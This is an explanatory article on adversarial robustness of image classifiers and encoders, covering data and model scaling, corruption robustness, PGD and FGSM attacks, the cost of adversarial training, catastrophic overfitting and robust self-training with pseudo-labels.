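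Orhan also checked what individual features in the networks respond to, using PGD to change a photograph so that it activated one feature as strongly as possible. Earlier research had found that in adversarially trained networks this produces recognisable patterns, which differ from feature to feature. In both the largest Instagram network and the ImageNet one, the changed image looked almost exactly like the original, so changes that a person would barely notice could still activate a feature strongly.

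Gilmer and colleagues had argued that weakness to corruptions and weakness to attacks both come from a general sensitivity to change. If so, a network that becomes more robust to one should also become more robust to the other. Orhan considered the PGD-10 results consistent with this theory, but the PGD-50 results remove most of that support. They do not refute the theory, because the smallest change needed to fool the networks could have grown while remaining below Orhan's large budget.

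### Is it the data or the size of the model?

Orhan had only one pair of networks that differed in data but not in architecture. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 released models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. By their count, the training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The top figure, for Google's WebLI, is probably too high because it appears to add the number of alt-texts to the number of images. This makes little difference to the results, which depend on the logarithm of the number of images.

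The team calls its tests black-box attacks, but most of them would count as corruptions or distribution shifts in the terms used so far. There are six categories:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- patterns of circles and other simple shapes laid over the image
- more varied patterns made of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on black or noisy backgrounds
- the corruptions from ImageNet-C
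- drawings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's classes.

The changes in these tests have no size limit, and many are obvious to a person. None of the tests searches for the change that a particular model handles worst, so the results don't show whether a model is robust to small perturbations computed from its gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing those next.

They measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. Averaging over the six categories, they fitted one line for the number of training images, D, and another for the number of weights, P:

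$$\text{ASR} = 55.5 - 3.16\log_{10} D \qquad\qquad \text{ASR} = 141.2 - 13.39\log_{10} P$$

So ten times more images went with a success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and ten times more weights with one about 13.4 points lower. But developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and the correlation between the two was 0.59 in this group. Some of the apparent benefit of data may really come from model size. The team therefore also fitted both together:

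$$\text{ASR} = 137.7 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} P$$

In the joint fit, the effect of model size hardly changes, but the effect of dataset size shrinks to about a seventh. Going from ImageNet to a dataset a thousand times larger lowers the predicted success rate by 9.5 points in the first fit and by only 1.4 points in the joint fit.

The joint fit may understate the effect of data, since the 36 models also differ in architecture and training method. Two of the CLIP models allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and a method of selecting training pairs, MetaCLIP. The success rate was 27.1% for the model trained on 400 million pairs and 24.3% for the one trained on 2.5 billion. That is a fall of about 3.5 points for every tenfold increase in data, close to the simple fit. However, another CLIP model of the same size, trained on only 2 billion pairs from two other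 collections, had a success rate of 18.5%. The source of the data or the training method can evidently matter more than a sixfold increase in data.

The most robust model was the largest DINOv2, with a success rate of 10.3%, though it was trained on only 142 million curated images. A SigLIP 2 model with almost the same number of weights, about 1.1 billion, came close after training on at least 70 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lead to careful selection of its data. That is plausible, but DINOv2 was also trained without text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

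Selecting training data can also create weaknesses. One CLIP model was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs that passed a strict quality filter. Changes of hue fooled it less often than they fooled the model trained on 400 million MetaCLIP pairs (10.8% against 16.1%), but a pattern of circles at about 55% opacity fooled it more often (87.7% against 83.0%). The team suspects the filter removed many pictures of partly hidden objects.

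Training on a specific kind of image change can improve accuracy on it more than scale does. In a ten-class test with heavy polygon patterns, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 26.2% of images correctly. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on lighter versions of these patterns got 87.2%, slightly more than the 86.5% of a medium-sized DINOv2. The six people who took the same test scored above 93%. But the fine-tuned network's improvement was narrow, and it still had trouble with patterns in unfamiliar colours.

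### How well do later models handle corruption?

Pre-training on more images also made later models more robust to corruption, but there are other ways to get a similar gain. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network designed in 2022. Trained on ImageNet alone, it had a corruption error of 44.6, slightly better than the 45.7 of Orhan's largest network, which was trained on hundreds of times as many distinct images. Pre-training ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images, reduced its error to 36.3. Every architecture that the team tested with and without this pre-training improved with it.

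The largest gain was for ViT-L, a large vision transformer, whose corruption error fell from 64.6 to 34.7. This partly reflects a poor starting point, since the version trained only on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 75.2%. A third version, which first learned to fill in hidden parts of images and then trained on ImageNet's labels, had a corruption error of 43.8. A better training method therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement without a larger dataset.

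Models pre-trained on hundreds of millions of images still lose accuracy under common kinds of image damage. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine fairly mild changes to photographs, such as JPEG compression at quality settings from 30 to 70. A large CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, 68.4% on clean images, fell by 9.4 points under glass blur, 7.0 under frost and 1.1 under changes of contrast. The average loss over the nine changes was 4.5 points for CLIP and 1.9 points for a linear probe on the largest DINOv2. On a dataset of food photographs, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. DINOv2 did better, but it was the larger model, and its classifier had been trained on labelled images from the task.

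To compare encoders more directly, the team measured how much altering an image changes its features. They rescaled each feature vector to length one, then found the smallest ball containing the features of the original image and all its altered versions. A radius of zero means the features did not change. Classifiers tended to lose more accuracy when the radius was larger.

Neither family was consistently better when the encoders were the same size. The average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under out-of-focus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger DINOv2 models had steadier features than smaller ones, while larger CLIP models generally had less steady features. The strong benefit of size that Zimmerli and colleagues found across 36 models therefore may not hold within every family.

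A small amount of targeted training can help here too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP encoder on 20,000 images with two goals: an image and its compressed copy should have similar features, and the features of clean images should stay close to what they were before. The radius for JPEG compression fell to about 0.06, while zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.4% to 68.0%. Without the second goal, the radius fell to 0.01, but accuracy dropped to 0.16%. The model had presumably learned to give all images nearly the same features, which satisfies the first goal but is useless for classification.

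It is less clear whether hashtag pre-training helps with natural distribution shift beyond raising ordinary accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested their models on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. A transformer pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 55.2% on ObjectNet. A larger transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K scored 85.2% and 56.6%. Across all the models they compared, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the shifted collections well, whatever the pre-training data, and they called the evidence on robustness inconclusive.

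### How well do later models withstand attacks?

Ordinary pre-training has brought at best small and inconsistent gains in robustness to worst-case attacks. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a range of perturbation sizes, including the small ones that Orhan's 50-step test left out. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K made ConvNeXt and the standard vision transformer somewhat more robust, but it made Swin less robust. Model size, the strongest factor for Zimmerli and colleagues, made little difference to models without adversarial training, all of which remained less robust than the adversarially trained ones. However, ImageNet-21K is much smaller than the web collections, so these results do not directly show what billions of images would do.

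Adversarial training often makes corruption robustness worse. It gave ConvNeXt-L a robust accuracy of 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, but raised its corruption error from 44.6 to 59.3. Swin-B's corruption error also rose, from 54.4 to 60.7, but that of a medium-sized standard transformer fell slightly, from 65.7 to 63.4.

Attacks on models with web-scale pre-training also suggest that scale alone does not make a model robust. CLIP loses all its zero-shot accuracy under white-box attack at 4/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA's average image-captioning score fell from 100.3 to 9.6 at 4/255, and to 5.1 at 8/255.

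Two other results are less one-sided. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which tests attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, neither PGD nor the paper's own attack succeeded more than 62% of the time against a detector built on DINOv2. The paper suggests that DINOv2's design may give attackers less useful gradients. If so, Orhan's experience suggests that a longer or different attack might do better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that PGD reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision less than that of LLaVA. But Llama started from a lower accuracy, and the two models differ in architecture as well as training, so the result can't be attributed to the amount of data.

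White-box tests of encoders released in 2025 and 2026 appear to be rare, if there are any. *Dithering Defense* (2026), for example, uses DINOv2 and the original SigLIP, both from 2023. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) does test SigLIP 2, which did better than CLIP on nearly all of its collections of difficult images, while a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP on some of them. But those images were not computed from SigLIP 2's gradients, as they would be in a white-box attack. It is therefore uncertain how well SigLIP 2, DINOv3 or Perception Encoder would withstand a strong white-box attack. There is little reason to expect them to do well, since their pre-training, like CLIP's, did not include adversarial examples.

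## Why is it hard to train such a model adversarially from scratch?

Ordinary pre-training does not protect a model against attacks. The obvious remedy is to add adversarial training, and the first obstacle is the compute this takes. Each training step needs K forward and backward passes for the PGD-K attack and one more to update the weights, so it takes about K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary step.

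### What would it cost?

Mahajan and colleagues trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images for 22 days, using about 20 GPU-years. The table multiplies that by K + 1, assuming the same hardware and number of updates.

| Attack steps | Cost relative to ordinary training | Days on 336 GPUs | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| K = 1 | 2 | 44 | 40 |
| K = 3 | 4 | 88 | 81 |
| K = 10 | 11 | 242 | 223 |

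These figures are projections, but timings on small networks roughly support the rule behind them. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one pass over CIFAR-10 took 104.9 seconds with PGD-7, 25.4 seconds with a single-step attack, and 13.1 seconds with a method that needs no extra passes. The first two times are 8.0 and 1.9 times the third, close to the 8 and 2 expected from the rule. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), PGD-7 took only 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, probably because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights, which saves part of the backward pass.

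Shafahi and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the number of attack steps. The low end corresponds to PGD-2 by the K + 1 rule. The high end is close to an earlier ImageNet run that trained against PGD-30 on 128 GPUs and used 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) give a narrower estimate for CLIP, that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more compute. They don't say how many attack steps this assumes, but it would fit roughly four to ten. Their own run used two to four. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that showing a model 5.12 billion full-size images under strong attack would take about 20 times as much compute as their own method, which used small images and weak attacks for most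 of training. They call the full version computationally infeasible.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues avoided the extra passes by using the same backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, which takes little extra computation. Their method, Free adversarial training, updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Since each backward pass allows only one attack step, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row so that the perturbation can improve over m steps. It divides the number of passes over the dataset by m, which keeps the total computation about the same as in ordinary training.

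On CIFAR-10, Free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and gave 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Training with PGD-7 took 5,418 minutes and gave 45.8%. On ImageNet, Free training was less accurate than training with PGD-2. At a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 with Free training (m = 4) scored 60.2% on clean images and 31.8% under PGD-100. Training with PGD-2 gave 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 3.5 times as long.

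Repeating batches is a more serious drawback with web-scale data. Free training suits datasets that a model would normally train on many times, such as ImageNet, but Mahajan and colleagues' network trained on each Instagram image only about twice, for a total of 7 billion images counting repeats. With m = 8, the same computation would cover only 875 million images, a quarter of the collection. Free training would therefore reduce the computation spent on attacks but lose most of the variety that makes web images attractive.

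Reusing gradients can also make training unstable. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, reports that simply reusing them had this effect and sometimes made the loss an invalid number.

### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The other way to save computation is to use a weaker attack. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step that moves every brightness value to the edge of the budget:

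$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Researchers had long dismissed training with FGSM because the resulting models failed against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it worked if the FGSM step started from a random point within the budget. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times.

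| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

All of these runs used the same techniques to speed up training, such as lower-precision arithmetic, so the differences in training time come from the methods. The same approach trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 hours on four GPUs, with 43.4% robust accuracy at 2/255.

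The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for a while, then loses all its robustness to PGD within about one pass over the data. It still resists the single-step attack used in training, so the failure does not show up in the training loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The shape of the loss explains this. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget, because the gradient then points the same way everywhere. If the loss curves, one long step can miss the maximum. Suppose a red value is 120, the budget is 4/255, and the loss peaks at 122 but falls below its starting level by 124. The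 gradient at 120 is positive, so FGSM goes straight to 124 and produces a harmless image. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can find the peak.

To measure how close the loss is to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

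Here η is random noise within the budget. The result, called gradient alignment, is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. In a network with only four filters, they traced the problem to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small amounts of noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify which filters were responsible in deep networks.

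This explains how the attack fails, but not why training makes it fail. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) argue in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that the collapse is a shortcut. Curving its loss so that FGSM misses lets the network rely on easy but fragile features instead of learning robust ones, which is harder. To test this, they added a faint class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and trained with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, which normally caused no collapse.

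Robust accuracy fell to zero when the strength of the patterns was close to the attacker's budget. The network did not use patterns that were much weaker than the budget, and it could safely rely on much stronger ones because the attacker could not remove them. A training recipe that is safe on one dataset may therefore fail on another, for example when moving from ImageNet to web images.

### Can the collapse be prevented?

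Random starts let FGSM training tolerate larger perturbations, but they don't prevent the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 tests, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. The benefit seems to come from making the average perturbation smaller, since FGSM with a shorter step and no randomness did equally well. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, though at larger budgets. Adding a penalty for low gradient alignment prevented the collapse at every budget tested, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM and roughly six times as long as ordinary training. PGD-5 takes about the same time, so the penalty removes most of FGSM's speed advantage.

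*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead of the attack. Pan saved the network every 100 batches and found that between two saved copies, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving step by step from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness, so the training loss does almost nothing to push the weights back.

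The running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan's remedy is to test the network regularly with PGD-10 on held-out images and reset its weights to the average if robustness drops. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them on any of three small datasets. Training with resets took about half the compute of multi-step training. However, the resets worked only when combined with extra loss terms that keep the average robust, and failed with plain FGSM training.

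*SORA* (2026) groups the many other proposed remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. The cause is still debated. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) says that a systematic and intuitive explanation is still missing, and proposes one based on backdoor attacks, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger.

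There is less evidence on larger images, but it is somewhat encouraging. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with random starts collapsed after three passes over the data while the plain version did not, the opposite of what they had seen on CIFAR-10. They lacked the computing power to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this result may have been chance. A team training on billions of images would be even less able to repeat a failed run.

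### What more computation does not solve

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, even when a developer has enough compute to run a strong attack at every step. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.0% on clean ImageNet images, and one trained with PGD-2 at 4/255 scored 64.1%. Larger perturbation budgets tend to reduce clean accuracy further. Wong and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks scored 60.9% at 2/255 and 55.5% at 4/255.

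The experiment with added patterns suggests one reason for the loss. A faint pattern that reveals the class is very useful on clean images, but an attacker can erase it if it is weaker than the attack budget. A robust network has to ignore the pattern, so it loses the accuracy the pattern would bring. Conversely, clean accuracy rose in Pan's collapsing network as robustness disappeared.

The size of this loss varies. With Free training at 4/255, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 raised clean accuracy from 60.2% to 64.4% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 36.0%, but training took 2.4 times as long. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Training* that too little training data can also worsen the trade-off. A larger model and more data may therefore narrow the gap, but running more attack steps alone does not.

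**Noisy labels.** Web labels also make it unclear what the attack should maximise. In the earlier example, the network gave the picture's two tags, #bear and #salmon, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, for a loss of 1.61. Suppose the picture also shows a river that nobody tagged. An attack could raise the probability of #river and lower the other two to 0.25 and 0.05, which increases the loss to about 2.19. Training on this example would then penalise the network for predicting #river, even though that tag is correct. Wrong hashtags cause a similar problem, because an attack that lowers the probability of a wrong tag moves the prediction in the right direction.

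This argument follows from the loss function, but how much such examples hurt in practice is an open question. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarially fine-tuning CLIP on noisy web images and captions gave better robustness than earlier methods that used a carefully curated dataset, which suggests that adversarial training can work on noisy data. But CLIP was already a capable model, and its robustness was tested at a small perturbation budget of 1/255, so the result doesn't settle what would happen when training from scratch.

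**Contrastive losses.** When a model is trained on captions, the strength of an attack also depends on which other captions are in the batch. In the earlier three-caption example, the photograph of a Boeing 737 had similarities of 0.30 to its own caption, 0.10 to the bear's and 0.20 to the Typhoon's. Suppose an attack swaps its similarities to its own caption and the Typhoon's. With γ = 10, the probability of the correct caption falls from 0.67 to 0.24, and "Typhoon at the air show" becomes the most probable match. Without the Typhoon's caption in the batch, the same altered photograph would still match its own caption with a probability of 0.73. An attack can only target wrong captions that are in the batch, so small or unvaried batches probably produce weak training examples.

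The caption features also change as the text encoder learns, so the attack's target keeps changing. *Double Visual Defense* and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* avoid this by using a frozen, pre-trained text encoder, so that only the image encoder learns from the attacks.

Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using averages over the batch, can also make the result for one image depend on the others in its batch. *Fast AdvProp* warns that if the same batch is used for both the attack and the training update, information can leak between images and let the network "cheat". It avoids this by using different subsets for the two.

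Most of the largest pre-trained encoders are now vision transformers, which can be sensitive to the details of adversarial training. In *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied single-step training with random starts to 19 transformers from five families on ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255. The transformers were generally more robust than the convolutional networks they tested. But in three of the families, robustness tended to fall as the models got larger, and one large model got steadily worse after a certain point in training. When the team repeated one run three times, training was very unstable and accuracy sometimes dropped to zero.

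Randomly leaving out some image patches made training more stable and reduced the compute it needed, though it could also reduce the final robustness. Leaving out the patches that had the least influence on the others worked better, matching the best earlier ImageNet results in 65% of the training time. A Swin transformer, whose attention is limited to small windows, trained steadily with no patches left out. All these runs used a single-step attack, which is weak, so some of the instability may come from the attack and not from the transformers.

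A developer must choose a type of attack and a budget, the largest change the attack may make, before knowing how people will use the model. Training with a small budget gives less protection against larger changes, while a large budget lowers accuracy on unaltered images for everyone, including users who face no attacker. Robustness to one type of change carries over only partly to others. Wang, Li and colleagues list a Swin-B network trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 to each brightness value. It scored 56.2% against that attack, 47.9% against an attack that limits the overall Euclidean size of the change, and 23.9% against one that limits the sum of all the changes, which allows large changes to a few values.

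### Leaving robustness to later users

These costs give laboratories a practical reason to pre-train for general features and leave robustness to the users who need it. Every user of a general-purpose encoder benefits from higher clean accuracy, but only some have to worry about attackers, and those users know better which attacks to expect. This explanation is inferred from the incentives, as laboratories are not on record as saying it. Some researchers do work on this basis. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) calls the cost of adversarially training foundation models infeasible, and instead trains a separate network that cleans up images before they reach an unchanged pre-trained model.

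The drawback is that many users may then have to do adversarial training separately. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives this as a reason to build robust foundation models, which would need adversarial training only once. It proves that, for a simplified kind of transformer and artificial classification tasks, adversarial pre-training can give the best possible robustness on new tasks without further adversarial training, while ordinary pre-training cannot, however many tasks it covers. Real image encoders are far more complicated, so the proof shows that the approach can work in principle, but not that it would justify 40 or more GPU-years of computation.

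## Can unlabelled and weakly labelled images supply the data that robustness needs?

Adversarial training seems to need more images as well as more computation. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Under attack, the network classified nearly all of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly.

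The usual way to improve robustness is to add training data, but labelling it by hand is expensive. Experiments on small images show that cheaply labelled or even computer-generated images can supply much of the data needed, as long as they resemble the images in the task and the model is trained on them adversarially.

### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial task that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example is a list of d numbers, much as an image is a list of brightness values, and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1:

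$$x = y\mu + \sigma g$$

Here y is the class, either +1 or −1, and μ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner has to discover. Each entry of g is random noise drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The Euclidean length of μ is √d, as it would be if every entry were 1. In that case, examples of class +1 average 1 in every entry, and examples of class −1 average −1.

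A simple way to learn from n labelled examples is to flip the sign of those from class −1 and take the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

To classify a new example, the learner multiplies each of the example's entries by the matching entry of w and adds the products. The sign of this total, called the score, is the predicted class.

Suppose that d is 160,000, slightly more than the number of brightness values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and that σ is 10. The noise in each entry is then ten times as large as the signal, so a single entry is little help in identifying the class. But the signal adds up over all the entries, while the noise mostly cancels. If the learner has seen one labelled example, the signal adds 160,000 to the score of a new example from class +1, and the noise typically changes the score by about 40,000, so the score has the wrong sign only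 about 3 times in 100,000.

Now let an attacker change every entry by up to ε = 0.25, a quarter of the signal. The most damaging choice is to move each entry in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. After one example, w is mostly noise, and its entries have an average size of about 8. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 0.25 × 160,000 × 8, or 320,000, which is twice the signal. With more examples, the noise in w averages out and the attack has less to exploit:

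| Labelled examples | Average size of the entries of w | Signal in the score | Reduction by the attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 160,000 | 321,000 | 99.997% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 160,000 | 163,000 | above 99.99% | about 45% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 160,000 | 106,000 | above 99.99% | 99.998% |

The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the dimension d, if σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d to keep the ordinary task equally hard. When d is 10,000, σ is 5, and a single example gives a robust accuracy of about 47%. When d is 16 times as large, it takes four examples to reach about the same accuracy.

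Schmidt and colleagues proved this in two parts. The first part concerns the averaging method. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, then 64ε²√d labelled examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability. For a smaller ε, one example is enough. The second part applies to every possible learning method. If μ is itself drawn at random from a standard normal distribution and σ is a fixed multiple of d^(1/4), the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, essentially a coin flip, whenever

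$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

for some constant c.

The proof of the second part describes an attack that works against any method. The best estimate of μ from n examples is close to zero in every entry when n is small. The attacker subtracts this estimate from new examples of class +1 and adds it to those of class −1. The budget allows this if no entry of the estimate is larger than ε. The two classes then can't be told apart using only those n examples, so no method can classify more than half of the new examples correctly.

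These results describe how the number of examples needed grows, but give little indication of the exact number. With d = 160,000 and ε = 0.25, the first part requires 1,600 examples, far more than the ten that were enough above, even though it assumes less noise. The second part, using constants derived in later work, gives a lower bound of less than one example.

The second part also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of μ. Schmidt and colleagues point out that prior information about the data could reduce the number of examples needed. Pre-training might be one source of such information.

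The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial task, every entry is exactly +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either black or white. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have many intermediate values.

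### Replacing labels with pseudo-labels

In the artificial task, one labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier but not a robust one. But the accurate classifier can label more examples. In the case with 160,000 entries, someone with one labelled example and ten unlabelled ones could label the ten with almost no errors, average them, and get nearly the same robust accuracy as with ten true labels.

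Two teams published this idea independently. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved that one labelled example is enough when combined with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to ε²√d. Up to a constant factor, this is the number of labelled examples that Schmidt and colleagues required. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result. Its proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as labelled ones, a factor that does not grow with the dimension.

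Wrong pseudo-labels slow this process but don't stop it. If a third of them are wrong, each wrong one cancels a right one, and the signal in the average falls to a third of μ. It still points in the right direction, but the noise must also shrink to a third, which takes about nine times as many examples. Irrelevant examples, which belong to neither class, have a similar effect. If only half the unlabelled examples are relevant, the learner needs about four times as many in total.

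For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues call the method robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets of images.

One network labels images for another, as in the teacher and student methods used for ordinary pre-training, but here only the second network has to be robust. The first processes only unmodified images, so it can be trained purely for clean accuracy.

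The third step uses a loss called TRADES, which separates being correct from being stable:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a clean image x with label or pseudo-label y. In the second term, D_KL measures how much the network's probabilities change when the attacker adds δ to the image. The weight β, which Carmon and colleagues set to 6, balances the two terms.

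The second term does not contain the label, so a wrong pseudo-label cannot affect it directly. This term also accounts for most of the difficulty. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of test images without any attack, and PGD-20 caused errors on another 41.5%.

### Results with real photographs

Carmon and colleagues took their unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures found by entering words into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection, but most of the other pictures show none of its ten classes. They therefore trained a selection network with an eleventh class for everything else, and kept the 50,000 images with the highest confidence in each of the ten classes. They also removed images very similar to those in the CIFAR-10 test set.

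Adding these 500,000 images raised accuracy under the strongest attack the team tried, at ε = 8/255, to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy rose too, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images also prevented the overfitting seen when training on CIFAR-10 alone, where robust accuracy on test images fell towards the end of training.

The same images did not improve robustness without adversarial training. A network trained on them in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 96.4%, which the attack reduced to zero. This matches the results for models pre-trained on billions of images.

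On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, extra training images improved robustness almost as much with pseudo-labels as with their true labels. SVHN has 73,000 standard training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Training on the standard set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

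Carmon and colleagues also found that robust self-training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels, instead of 50,000, still matched the best earlier model. The 8,000 figure slightly understates the labelling required, because the network that selected the unlabelled images had learned from all 50,000 labels.

Uesato and colleagues tested how many wrong labels adversarial training can tolerate. In one test they replaced some labels with random wrong ones, and in another they used pseudo-labels from progressively weaker classifiers. The second test is more realistic because a weak classifier makes the same mistake on similar images, much as Instagram users may put the same wrong hashtag on similar pictures.

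Robust accuracy hardly changed when the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, robust accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than without the additional images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to wrong labels, and lost about 0.8 points of clean accuracy for each additional percentage point of them. Uesato and colleagues think that the extra images mainly teach the network to give stable answers, which doesn't require correct labels.

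**Irrelevant images.** The choice of images matters more. Uesato and colleagues also used Tiny Images, but selected them by search word and by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no "none of these" class. The table shows results for one architecture under a stronger attack than the 20-step attack they used elsewhere.

| Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
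|---|---|---|
| none (best earlier model) | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

They attribute the drop at 500,000 images to pictures that belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues gained about seven points with the same number of images from the same collection. Their better selection method probably explains part of the difference, but the two teams' training settings also differed. When Carmon and colleagues deliberately mixed in random images, a set that was 80% relevant worked about as well as their normal one, and a set that was 50% relevant still helped noticeably. A completely irrelevant set brought almost no gain but did no harm.

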